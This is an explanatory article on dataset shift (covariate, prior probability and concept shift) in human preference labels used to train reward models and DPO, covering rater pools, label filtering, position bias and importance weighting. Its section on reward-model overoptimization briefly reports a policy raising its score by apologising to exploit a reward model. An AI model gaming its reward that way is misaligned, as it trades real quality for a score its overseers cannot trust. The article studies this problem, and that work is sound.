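# Covariate, prior and concept shift in human preference labels

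## Preference data and the three kinds of dataset shift

Covariate shift, prior probability shift and concept shift are three ways in which data can change between when a developer trains a machine-learning model and when people use it. These shifts can occur in human preference labels. Each label records which of two responses a person liked better. AI companies collect large numbers of these labels and use them to train the language models behind chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

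Preference labels arrive over weeks or months. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes a typical data vendor contract as six weeks of weekly batches, with the first used mostly for calibration. Meta gathered the preference data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages. From one batch to the next, the prompts may cover different subjects, a newer model may write the responses, and the raters may be different people or may have changed their minds. A developer who pools the batches treats them all as samples from one source, and whether that does any harm depends on which of these things changed.

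### Preference datasets and reward models

A preference dataset is a set of records, each with a prompt, two responses to it and a rater's choice between them. One record might hold the prompt "How long should I boil an egg?", a first response of one line ("Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a firm one"), a second response of four paragraphs on altitude and ice baths, and the choice "first response". The prompt is x, the responses are a and b, in the order the rater sees them, and the choice is c. The input is z = (x, a, b).

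Interfaces differ in the choices they offer. Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, lets them choose a tie. A common five-point scale runs from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other, with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no middle option. Lambert notes that developers usually discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only which response won.

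To get from choices to a training signal, most developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each response has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the rater's choice is a noisy reflection of the difference between the two rewards:

P(rater prefers a to b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. The predictions depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change them. The formula doesn't allow for ties, so a developer who collects them has to drop them or extend the model.

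A reward model is a model trained to supply these scores. Typically it is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice they minimise the average, over all records, of

−log σ(r(x, chosen response) − r(x, rejected response))

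When the model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, this loss is 0.13, and when it scores it two points below, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore changes the model most on pairs it ranks incorrectly. If 75 of 100 raters prefer a to b, the loss for that pair is lowest when the model scores a about 1.1 points above b, the lead at which the formula gives a 75% probability of choosing a. A fitted reward model estimates P(c | z), the probability of each choice given what the rater saw, but the loss does not estimate P(z), how often each kind of prompt and response appears.

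Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to produce responses with high reward. The policy is the language model that writes the responses, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed a shortcut in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against a fixed reference model. It uses the same Bradley-Terry loss, but replaces the reward of a response y to a prompt x with β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and β is a constant that controls how far the policy may move from the reference model.

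### Dataset shift and its three kinds

The definitions most useful here come from Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. Dataset shift, in their usage, is any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and labels in training and the one in use: P_train(z, c) ≠ P_test(z, c). A joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of input and label, and it splits into two factors in either of two ways:

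P(z, c) = P(c | z) P(z) = P(z | c) P(c)

Each kind of shift is a change in one factor while the other factor in the same product holds still.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Direction of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(z) | P(c \| z) | input causes label |
| Prior probability shift | P(c) | P(z \| c) | label causes input |
| Concept shift | P(c \| z) | P(z) | input causes label |
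| Concept shift | P(z \| c) | P(c) | label causes input |

"Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable. Amos Storkey gives an example of covariate shift in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a 2009 volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. In his example, a model predicts a person's risk of lung cancer in five years' time from recent smoking habits, and the government then bans smoking in public places. The overall rate of lung cancer will fall because fewer people are heavy smokers, but the risk for someone who still smokes twenty cigarettes a day stays the same, so a good model's prediction for that person still holds. A change in how often each label occurs therefore does not prove that there has been prior probability shift.

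Storkey illustrates prior probability shift with a spam filter. Suppose half of all mail is spam when an engineer trains the filter, and the share later rises to 80%, while spammers and ordinary correspondents write just as they did before. P(c) has changed but P(z | c) has not. By Bayes' rule, the odds that any given message is spam are now four times what they were, so a message that had a 50% chance of being spam now has an 80% chance, and one that had a 20% chance now has a 50% chance. An engineer who knows the new share can substitute it for the old one in the formula and leave the rest of the filter alone. If the spammers change their wording, that correction is no longer enough, because P(z | c) has changed, which is concept shift (the table's last row).

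Translation provides an example of concept shift in the other direction, where the label is a response to the input. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, points out that professional translators may follow slightly different conventions. If a project replaces its translators midway, it can get different translations for the same kind of sentences.

An example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues shows why they consider concept shift the hardest of the three. The input is a single number z, and in training the probability of label 1 is 1 / (1 + e^(−z/0.2)), which is close to zero for inputs well below zero and close to one for inputs well above it. In their covariate shift, the clusters of inputs move from around −2 and 2 to around −1 and 1, and the rule stays the same. In their concept shift, the inputs stay where they were and the rule changes, so that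 label 1 now belongs to inputs between −2 and 2. The probability of label 1 for an input of −1 rises from less than 1% to more than 99%. A model trained under the old rule would be confidently wrong about that input, and inspecting the inputs alone could not reveal the error, because their distribution has not changed.

### Which way the cause runs

The last column of the table uses a division of classification problems by causal direction, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues take from Tom Fawcett and Peter Flach. They write X for the input and Y for the label, which the table calls z and c. In an X→Y problem the input causes the label, as in credit card fraud, where a user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. In a Y→X problem the label causes the input, as in medical diagnosis, where the disease produces the symptoms a doctor uses to infer it. The division matters because they confine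 covariate shift to X→Y problems and prior probability shift to Y→X problems.

The restriction is mathematically unnecessary, because any joint distribution factors both ways, but it matters when an outside event changes one of the distributions. If a flu epidemic doubles the number of sick people, flu still produces the same symptoms, but a patient with a cough is more likely to have flu. Someone who wrongly modelled symptoms as causing disease would see both the distribution of symptoms, P(z), and the probability of disease given symptoms, P(c | z), change, and might conclude that the disease itself had changed. Storkey points out that a model of P(c | z) can perform well while nothing shifts, whatever the true causal direction, and that this success is no evidence that it will perform well after a shift. Reward models are of this type. A rater reads the pair and then chooses, which suggests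 an X→Y problem, and prior probability shift then has no obvious place in preference data.

Both factors can also change at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues (2012) mention this possibility for completeness but set it aside, partly because they thought it rarer and partly because they considered such shifts "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (Tasche, 2022) addresses part of this problem. It examines a proposed type of shift that covers both covariate shift and prior probability shift, and shows that the new inputs alone do not fully determine the shift; one also needs some labels from the new data or further assumptions. The 2012 judgment therefore applies less to a new batch of preference data, which comes with labels, than to new inputs without labels.

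The strict definition of concept shift, which holds P(z) fixed, fits preference data badly for a related reason. New batches nearly always bring new prompts or responses, so a change in the raters' judgment will seldom be the only change. Some of the older definitions that Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected count any change in P(c | z) as concept shift, whether or not P(z) also changes. This wider definition is the practical one for preference labels. It overlaps with prior probability shift, which also changes P(c | z), as the spam filter showed, but prior probability shift can be recognised by its fixed P(z | c).

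### Where the terms come from

The term covariate shift goes back to Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). He had in mind sample surveys and designed experiments, where the people or conditions a researcher observes are distributed differently from the whole population. To correct for this, he weighted each observation by how much more common its covariates are in the population than in the sample, a technique now known as importance weighting.

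The wider term, dataset shift, comes from the 2009 volume, which grew out of a workshop at the 2006 Neural Information Processing Systems conference. Storkey's chapter lists six forms, each with its own causal diagram: covariate shift, prior probability shift, sample selection bias, imbalanced data, domain shift (a change in how something is measured) and source component shift (a change in how much each of several sources contributes). The list omits concept shift, although researchers had been writing about "concept drift" since the 1980s.

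By 2012, researchers were using these terms inconsistently. In a survey that year, Moreno-Torres and colleagues found dataset shift under half a dozen other names, including "changing environments", "contrast mining" and "fracture points". Covariate shift was also called "population drift", and its definition varied. Most writers took it to mean that P(c | z) stays fixed. David Cieslak and Nitesh Chawla, who also co-wrote the survey, had defined it as a case where P(c | z) changes, which is nearly the opposite. Another team had given two non-equivalent definitions in a single paper.

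The survey did not entirely settle the terminology. Its closing summary describes prior probability shift as a change in P(c) with P(c | z) fixed, which contradicts the article's earlier formal definition and would be a case of covariate shift. Label shift has since become another common name for prior probability shift, and it is the one Michel uses.

### Kinds of shift and their causes

Sample selection bias, which Storkey's list treats as a form of shift in its own right, is in the scheme of Moreno-Torres and colleagues a cause of shift. It occurs when some members of a population are more likely than others to end up in the data. A street survey under-represents people who have trouble walking, and a survey in a railway station catches holidaymakers more easily than commuters in a hurry. Some researchers had used the term as a synonym for covariate shift, which the 2012 survey rejects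 as a mistake, and a little algebra shows why. Let s = 1 mean that an example got into the sample. Then

P(c | z, s = 1) = P(c | z) × P(s = 1 | z, c) / P(s = 1 | z)

and everything turns on what the selection depends on.

A lender learns who repays only from the applicants it approved. If it approved them using only the application form, which is the input z, the fraction equals one and P(c | z) is the same among approved applicants as among all applicants. The mix of applicants differs, so this is covariate shift. If the loan officer also acts on an unrecorded impression of the applicant, and that impression predicts default fairly well, the fraction is no longer one. Applicants with identical forms then repay more often in the lender's records than in the population, and a model fitted to those records overestimates how often everyone else would repay.

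Selection can depend on the label alone. For example, a researcher may build a diagnostic dataset with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients because the disease is rare. This changes the proportions of the two groups but not the symptoms within each, so it produces prior probability shift of a known size. If inclusion is purely random, the dataset is smaller but there is no shift.

One cause can thus produce any of the three kinds of shift, or none. The passage of time can also produce any of them. Moreno-Torres and colleagues note, for example, that spammers who adapt to a filter can cause any kind of shift. Michel likewise separates "mechanistic" categories, defined by which factor of the distribution changes, from categories defined by events in the world. A change of labelling vendor halfway through a contract is one such event. A developer who knows that it happened still has to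 find out whether the new vendor's raters saw different pairs, judged the same pairs differently, or both.

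## What each kind of shift means for a pair of responses

A preference record comes about in four steps. Someone writes a prompt, one or more language models write two responses to it, a rater takes on the comparison, and the rater chooses. If k stands for the rater, the probability of any particular record is a product with one factor for each step:

P(x, a, b, k, c) = P(x) × P(a, b | x) × P(k) × P(c | x, a, b, k)

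The second factor covers which models write the responses and which response appears first on the screen. The third is P(k) because the formula assumes that raters receive pairs at random. If a vendor sends coding questions to programmers, the third factor becomes P(k | x).

The first two factors together give P(z), the distribution of what raters see. A change in only those factors is covariate shift. A change in the last factor, meaning that a given rater would now choose differently on a given pair, is concept shift. A change in P(k), the mix of raters, can count as either, depending on whether the dataset records who the raters were.

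That leaves no factor for prior probability shift, as expected in an X→Y problem. Preference data has one clear exception, when developers delete records because of their labels. For ordinary two-way choices, though, a symmetry argument leads to the same conclusion as the causal argument.

### New prompts and new response models

Developers cause covariate shift on purpose. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta collected preference data in six rounds. After each round, Meta had annotators compare responses from several newly trained models, with the two responses in each pair coming from different models. It also made the prompts more complex as Llama 3 improved. Both P(x) and P(a, b | x) therefore changed from round to round.

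Such changes also alter how often each label occurs, because

P(c) = Σ P(c | z) P(z), summed over all inputs z

*Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) points out that label frequencies cannot change unless P(z) or P(c | z) does. Suppose raters call 10% of lopsided pairs and 50% of close pairs a near-tie. If close pairs grow from a quarter of the data to three quarters, the share of near-ties doubles from 20% to 40%, although no rater has changed their standards. This is not prior probability shift, because the mix of pairs labeled near-tie also changes, with close pairs rising from about 63% of near-ties to about 94%.

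*Llama 2* (2023) reports that over Meta's 14 weekly batches, the share of pairs that annotators marked "negligibly better or unsure" rose sharply, while the share marked "significantly better" fell. Meta attributes this to its improving models, which more often produced two good answers and so made it harder to pick a winner. That would be covariate shift, as in Storkey's example of the smoking ban. But Meta was also adding annotators during those weeks, so a change in the mix of annotators may have contributed.

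### Why two-way choices leave almost no room for prior probability shift

Suppose a website shows two responses in random order, and the order has no effect on what people choose. If 80% of raters prefer a to b, the first response wins 80% of the time when a comes first and 20% when b comes first. Over both orders, the first response wins half the time.

The same holds for every pair. Let p(a, b) be the probability that a rater who sees a first and b second picks the first response. If order has no effect, then p(a, b) + p(b, a) = 1, an assumption that Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, state explicitly as part of the standard model. Since both orders are equally common,

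P(c = first) = average over pairs of ½ [p(a, b) + p(b, a)] = ½

Prior probability shift requires a change in P(c), which cannot happen here. Even if all the raters reversed their preferences, the first response would still win half the time.

The usual correction for prior probability shift can't be applied here either. In the spam example, a new share of spam multiplied the odds for every message by the same number, which adds a constant to the log-odds. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that the first response wins are r(x, a) − r(x, b), and swapping the two responses reverses the sign. If a nonzero constant were added, the probability that a wins when listed first and the probability that b wins when listed first would no longer sum to one. A standard reward model therefore has no constant term that an engineer could adjust for a new P(c).

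Many datasets do not keep the display order. They store each record as a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, so the label is the same in every record. If raters start to prefer shorter answers, more short answers appear in the "chosen" column.

An even split between A and B is weak evidence about the raters, because a researcher can create it afterwards. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, combined 27,734 comparisons from three human preference datasets and randomly assigned the two responses in each pair to the labels A and B. The response the humans preferred was then labelled B almost exactly 50% of the time. That would have happened even if the original raters had strongly favoured whichever response came first on their screens, because the new order was unrelated to the one they saw. Three AI judges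 read the pairs in the new order. Gemini 3 Flash chose B 52.1% of the time, GPT-5.1 53.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.2%. Since the order was random, these departures from 50% are real position effects.

### When label frequencies can change

Position effects are one way to break the symmetry, and ties are another. If raters can call a tie, symmetry still requires the first and second responses to win equally often, but the share of ties can take any value. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked chatbot users whether they liked answers that drew on their personal memories, and 148 of the 821 judgments it kept, or 18%, were ties. Arena's visitors have come to use its separate "both are bad" vote more often. With graded ratings, strong preferences can also become rarer, as they did at Meta, provided they do so equally on both sides.

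Position effects also occur in human data, where it can be hard to tell what caused them. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found that annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They suggest that stronger models may have written the second response more often, which concerns P(a, b | x), or that annotators may have been more impressed by whatever they read last, which concerns P(c | x, a, b, k).

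The annotators had also rated each response separately for helpfulness, and the second response scored higher in 39.3% of tasks, against 33.9% for the first. This is consistent with the second responses being better, but the same people gave both kinds of rating, so the order could have influenced both. The follow-up dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), also has a slight bias, and its documentation offers the same two explanations. If the second responses really were better, and the developers balanced response quality across the two positions in a later batch, the gap would disappear without any change in the annotators.

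The position effect is easy to isolate with AI judges, because a researcher can show the judge every pair in both orders. An unbiased judge would then pick the first text exactly half the time. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Manakul and Gales, 2023) tested small models of the time this way and found shares far from one half. One model picked the first text 89% of the time on one task, and another picked it only 13% of the time on a different task. For one model judging the factual consistency of summaries, rewording the question moved the share by 39 percentage points. The texts were the same, so the rewording changed P(c | z).

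To correct the bias, they multiplied the odds in every comparison by a constant α, chosen so that each position won half the time:

corrected p = αp / (αp + 1 − p)

The same formula corrects a spam filter when the share of spam changes. Here it addresses a different problem, a faulty rule for choosing, and it works to the extent that the position effect multiplies the odds by roughly the same number in every pair. For one model, the correction raised accuracy on factual consistency from 70.3% to 76.7%. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses a simpler method, which has the judge compare each pair in both orders, keeps the preference if the two judgments agree, and otherwise picks a winner at random. This guarantees symmetry but turns some of the position effect into noise.

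Label frequencies can also change when one slot always holds the same type of answer. In the memory study, 87 participants compared answers to their own ChatGPT queries. A model wrote one answer with access to notes about the participant and the other without them, so the natural labels are "with memory" and "without memory", and neither has to occur 50% of the time. When the model was told to use the notes where relevant, participants preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%. When it was encouraged to bring in personal context wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* accordingly includes a constant in its log-odds that the ordinary Bradley-Terry model lacks.

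A change in P(c) alone does not make this a prior probability shift. The participants' verdicts became less favourable when the instructions produced different answers, so covariate shift is the more natural description. Prior probability shift would also require the distribution of pairs within each label to stay the same, which it seldom does when the responses are new.

### Deleting records because of their labels

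P(z | c) does stay exactly the same in one case. For Llama 3, Meta's annotators graded each preference as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better", and Meta trained on only the top two grades.

Suppose a developer keeps each record with a probability q(c) that depends on the label and nothing else, and let s = 1 mark the records that survive. Then

P(z | c, s = 1) = P(z | c) × q(c) / q(c) = P(z | c)

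P(c | s = 1) = P(c) q(c) / Σ P(c′) q(c′), summed over all labels c′

The mix of pairs within each label is unchanged and only the proportions of the labels differ, which is prior probability shift by definition. It can occur in an X→Y problem because the selection happens after the rater has chosen and depends directly on the label. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this kind of selection "missing at random-class".

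The effect on a reward model can be large. Imagine a pair of responses on which 100 raters divide as follows:

| Label | All records | After dropping slight preferences |
|---|---|---|
| a is much better | 30 | 30 |
| a is slightly better | 20 | 0 |
| b is slightly better | 40 | 0 |
| b is much better | 10 | 10 |
| Share preferring a | 50% | 75% |

A reward model trained on all the records should give a and b equal scores, but one trained on the filtered records should score a about 1.1 points higher than b.

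A developer may have good reason to keep only clear preferences. In the memory study, ten participants repeated some of their judgments three days later. They chose the same side again 74% of the time when they had first called an answer much better, but only 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The researchers therefore kept only 291 clear preferences for their reward model. The filter still changes what the model learns, because it gives more weight to people with strong opinions about a pair.

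If q(c) is known and above zero for every label, the developer can undo the shift by weighting each remaining record by 1 / q(c). For instance, a developer who deleted half of the ties can count each remaining tie twice. Meta's filter set q to zero for two of the four grades, so reweighting the remaining records cannot restore the missing ones.

The result depends on the filter using only the label. A program that deleted pairs with nearly identical wording would select on z and cause covariate shift. Real pipelines can combine several rules. Wang and colleagues had three to five annotators score most pairs from −3 to 3, and used the rounded average of the three closest scores as the label. They deleted the 22% of pairs with a label of zero, a rule that uses only the label. They also deleted the 10% of pairs whose three closest scores were more than two points apart, a rule that depends on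 more than the averaged label.

The kind of shift also changes if the developer discards the grades after filtering and keeps only which response won. In the example, filtering then raises the probability of choosing a from 50% to 75% for the same pair. If the display order was random, the first response still wins half of all comparisons. P(c | z) has changed but P(c) has not, so the same filtering is a concept shift in the two-way data.

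### When the dataset does not record the rater

A similar ambiguity affects changes in the rater pool. Suppose that members of group G prefer response a to response b with probability 0.8, and members of group H prefer it with probability 0.3. In the first batch 70% of raters belong to G, and in the second only 40% do. The share of raters who prefer a is

first batch: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65

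second batch: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50

If the dataset records each rater's group and the reward model takes it as an input, this is covariate shift, because one kind of input has become more common and the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 still hold. If the dataset doesn't record the group, the same pair now gets a different distribution of choices, which is concept shift, even though no rater changed their mind. A reward model fitted to the first batch would score response a about 0.6 points above response b, and one fitted to the second would score them equally.

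Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's input "hidden context". Their main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on feedback pooled from all customers teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which hurts the students who need it. If the company later attracted more low-income customers, the pooled preference could reverse. Without the income data, this would look like a change in what customers want.

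Pooling also makes changes in the responses riskier. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if raters compare all pairs of responses equally often, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their pooled choices ranks each response by its average probability of beating the others. The ranking therefore depends on which other responses are in the set.

In extreme cases, covariate shift alone can make a reward model badly wrong. For example, three equal-sized groups of raters might rank responses a, b and d differently: the first a, b, d; the second b, d, a; the third d, a, b. Two thirds of raters then prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to d, and two thirds prefer d to a, so no set of scores can fit all three comparisons. A reward model trained on only the first two comparisons scores a about 0.7 points above b, and b about 0.7 points above d. It therefore predicts that 80% of raters will prefer a to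 d, when only 33% do. When the third comparison starts to appear, the shift is purely covariate because P(c | z) has not changed for any pair.

In both examples raters receive pairs at random. On Arena, visitors write their own prompts, so the rater influences both the input and the choice. In causal terms the rater is a confounder, a common cause of two variables. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) proves that a change in the distribution of a confounder can alter the observed P(y | x), in the paper's notation, even though the mechanism that produces y has not changed. In its medical example, severely ill patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If severe cases become more common, the link between treatment and recovery may change although the drug works as well as before. Similarly, if Arena attracted more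 programmers, it would get more coding prompts, and the votes on any given coding prompt might come from a different mix of people.

Recording who the raters are is not always possible and may not be enough. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note that preference datasets do not reliably include rater IDs. They also suggest that the same person may choose differently under sustained stress, for example after long shifts labelling disturbing content. If many raters are under the same strain for months, collecting more labels will not average the effect away. This is a hypothesis, and they present no measurements of it in preference data. If they are right, a dataset with perfect rater IDs could still show a concept shift, and recording working conditions as well would turn it into a covariate shift.

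*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), a study of how a news recommender can change its own audience, uses the two terms in a way that depends on this kind of record. It calls a change in the user base covariate shift and a change in a given user's interests concept shift. In its simulation, a user of some type arrives, the system picks an article to put at the top, and the user clicks on something. Users whose interests match the top article become more likely to return, and every user becomes more interested in the topic they have just seen. The paper measures covariate shift by how far the mix of user types has moved from the initial mix, and concept shift by how far each type's interests have moved from where they started.

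Krueger and colleagues built both effects into their simulation, so it isn't evidence of how often either occurs in reality. It does show that the two can be measured separately, which is possible because the recommender receives the user's type as input. A typical reward model receives only the prompt and the responses. In preference data, a new mix of raters therefore corresponds to Krueger and colleagues' covariate shift only if the model's input also identifies the rater or the rater's type. Otherwise, both kinds of change appear as concept shift.

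### Replaced judges, new guidelines and new options

An AI judge is a rater too, so replacing one judge with another changes P(k). In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first response won on 21 of 29 questions (72%) with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and on 17 (59%) with GPT-4.1-mini. With so few questions, the difference could easily be chance.

Comparing label frequencies can also miss most of the changes in labels. In the larger comparison by Wedgwood and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash chose response B only about two percentage points more often than humans did, but it disagreed with the human choice on 29.5% of pairs. Some of this disagreement was systematic. All three AI judges tended to favour answers based on concrete structures and measurable processes over answers that accepted flexibility and uncertainty, while humans tended to favour the opposite.

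Disagreement alone does not prove a concept shift, because choices are partly random. Suppose a rater has a fixed 80% chance of choosing one particular response in each pair. If asked about a pair twice, the rater will choose the same response 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Participants in the memory study also chose the same response in 68% of their 75 repeated judgments, so their inconsistency is not evidence that anyone's preferences changed in those three days.

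Revised guidelines change P(c | x, a, b, k) directly, because the same people then judge the same pairs by a different standard. Anthropic's early dataset combined two standards from the start. Raters chose the more helpful response in one part and the less harmful one in the other. A change in the balance between the parts is a covariate shift if the model's input includes the instruction that applied to each record, and a concept shift if it doesn't.

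But recording the instruction helps only if the older data already contains choices made under both the old and new instructions. When a company issues new guidelines, it can add the version number to the input and call the change a covariate shift, but the old records contain no choices made under the new version, so no one can tell from them how raters will apply it. The same problem arises with a judge or rater who has no earlier labels.

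Adding a tie option changes the set of possible labels, and with it P(c | z). Discarding the ties doesn't necessarily restore the old data. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a when they have to choose. When they can also call a tie, half do, 40% choose a and 10% choose b. The share for a among those who still choose rises to 80%, because most of the people who call a tie would otherwise have picked b.

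Wang and colleagues left out a tie option to make annotators look harder for differences. Even when two responses had the same helpfulness score, the annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. A tie option might have hidden some of those preferences.

The table lists these sources of drift by the factor they change. An asterisk marks those whose category depends on what the dataset records.

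| Source of drift | What changes | Category |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts | P(x) | Covariate shift |
| New response models | P(a, b \| x) | Covariate shift |
| New rater pool* | P(k) | Covariate shift if the input includes the traits that affect raters' choices; otherwise concept shift |
| Revised guidelines* | P(c \| x, a, b, k) | Concept shift; covariate shift if the input includes the version, but old records cannot show how raters apply a new one |
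| Raters changing their minds* | P(c \| x, a, b, k) | Concept shift, unless the input includes the cause, such as fatigue |
| New tie option* | The set of labels and P(c \| x, a, b, k) | Concept shift; covariate shift if the input includes the interface version, with the same limit as for guidelines |
| Label-based filtering* | Which records survive | Prior probability shift if the dataset keeps the full label; concept shift if it drops the grades that the filter used |
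| Replaced AI judge* | P(k), with the judge as rater | Covariate shift if the input identifies the judge; otherwise concept shift |

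## New responses from a model in training, corrected by reweighting

During reinforcement learning, a policy's responses become less like the ones raters compared. After enough training, its reward-model score keeps rising while the quality of its responses, as judged by people, levels off or falls. This is called reward-model overoptimization. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had accidentally learned to score responses containing apologies highly, so a policy could raise its score by apologising.

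*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats overoptimization as covariate shift. As the policy trains, P(a, b | x) changes but the raters' rule P(c | z) stays the same, and the reward model becomes inaccurate on the new responses. The paper corrects for this without new labels by retraining the reward model on the old comparisons, with more weight on the pairs that the current policy would be likely to write.

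### Why unchanged preferences do not make the shift harmless

If the raters' rule has not changed, a reward model that learned it correctly should still be right. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves a version of this. If some set of scores reproduces every choice probability exactly, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to unlimited data predicts the right probability for every pair in the data, however rare.

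The earlier example of three groups of raters showed that preferences may not match any set of scores. A milder conflict is enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose ten raters rank three responses to the same prompt. Five rank them A, B, C. Two rank them B, C, A, two rank them C, A, B, and one ranks them C, B, A. Each rater is consistent, and together they give

P(A over B) = 0.7, P(B over C) = 0.7, P(A over C) = 0.5

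In the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply along a chain. A probability of 0.7 means odds of about 2.33 to 1, so if A is preferred to B and B to C at those odds, the model implies odds of about 5.44 to 1 for A over C, a probability of 0.845. But A and C are in fact equally preferred, so the model is misspecified, meaning that no parameter values let it represent the true rule. What it learns depends on which pairs the raters saw.

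| Pairs in the data | Lead of A over B in score | P(A over B) | P(B over C) | P(A over C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True preferences | none fits | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| A-B and B-C | +0.85 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.845 |
| A-C and B-C | −0.85 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| All three equally often | +0.27 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

A model fitted to the pairs A-B and B-C ranks A above B, but one fitted to A-C and B-C ranks B above A, even though the raters and their preferences are the same. Pukdee and colleagues trace this to the Bradley-Terry loss. Apart from a constant, the loss is the average KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the true and predicted choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs. When the model can't fit every pair, it fits the common ones at the expense of the rare ones.

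A policy in training changes these frequencies. Suppose it starts by writing B 80% of the time and A and C 10% of the time each. If the two responses in a pair are independent samples, there are eight A-B pairs and eight B-C pairs for every A-C pair, and the fitted reward model scores A 0.68 points above B. Later the policy writes C 80% of the time and A and B 10% of the time each. There are now eight A-C pairs and eight B-C pairs for every A-B pair, and a reward model fitted to these pairs scores B 0.50 points above A.

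Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove a result that explains the reversal. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives every response the correct average probability of beating a response drawn from the policy that generated the data. In the example, if each response has a 50% chance of beating itself, A wins 66% of the time against the early policy's responses and B wins 50%. Against the later policy's responses, A wins 52% and B wins 64%. Siththaranjan and colleagues analysed the case where all responses are equally common, in which ranking them by this average is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count.

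Near-duplicate responses can have a similar effect. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) demonstrates this with descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotators, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original comparisons scored descriptions about romance highest on average. When the dataset included additional near-copies of some descriptions, those about art scored highest. This is one illustration, and the paper draws no conclusion about how often near-copies cause trouble in practice.

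A model can also be misspecified because it has too few parameters. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example in which the raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single adjustable parameter, and any change that makes the first response more likely relative to the third makes the second less likely by the same factor. If nearly all the data compare the first response with the third, DPO correctly raises the first but also lowers the second, which is the best of the three. The trained policy favours the second-best response and earns a lower average reward than the policy it started from. A larger model would solve this problem, but not the problem of A, B and C, where no set of scores is right.

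Munos and colleagues propose a model that takes both responses as input and predicts the probability that a rater prefers one to the other. It does not have to give each response a score, so it can represent 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5 exactly. They argue that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, its predictions do not depend on how often each pair occurred. In that case, a developer could keep the model between training rounds and add new data, whereas a reward model would have to be completely relearned. They acknowledge that with limited data or an approximate model, accuracy still depends on which pairs are common.

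With no scores to maximise, Munos and colleagues instead train the policy to win at least half the time, on average, against any other policy. In the example, a policy that always writes A would achieve this, since A beats B and ties with C.

### Deriving the importance weight

Ackermann and colleagues keep the usual reward model and change the data it fits. They want to minimise the average loss on records that the current policy would produce. Let P_old be the distribution of the records they have, and P_new the distribution of records they would get if raters compared the current policy's responses. The loss on one record is ℓ. Then

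average loss under P_new = Σ P_new(x, a, b, c) ℓ(x, a, b, c)

= Σ P_old(x, a, b, c) × [P_new(x, a, b, c) / P_old(x, a, b, c)] × ℓ(x, a, b, c)

with both sums over all possible records. The two lines are equal because the second only multiplies and divides by P_old. It is an average over the old records, in which each loss has a weight

w = P_new(x, a, b, c) / P_old(x, a, b, c)

A record's probability has factors for the prompt, the responses and the choice, so the weight is a product of three ratios:

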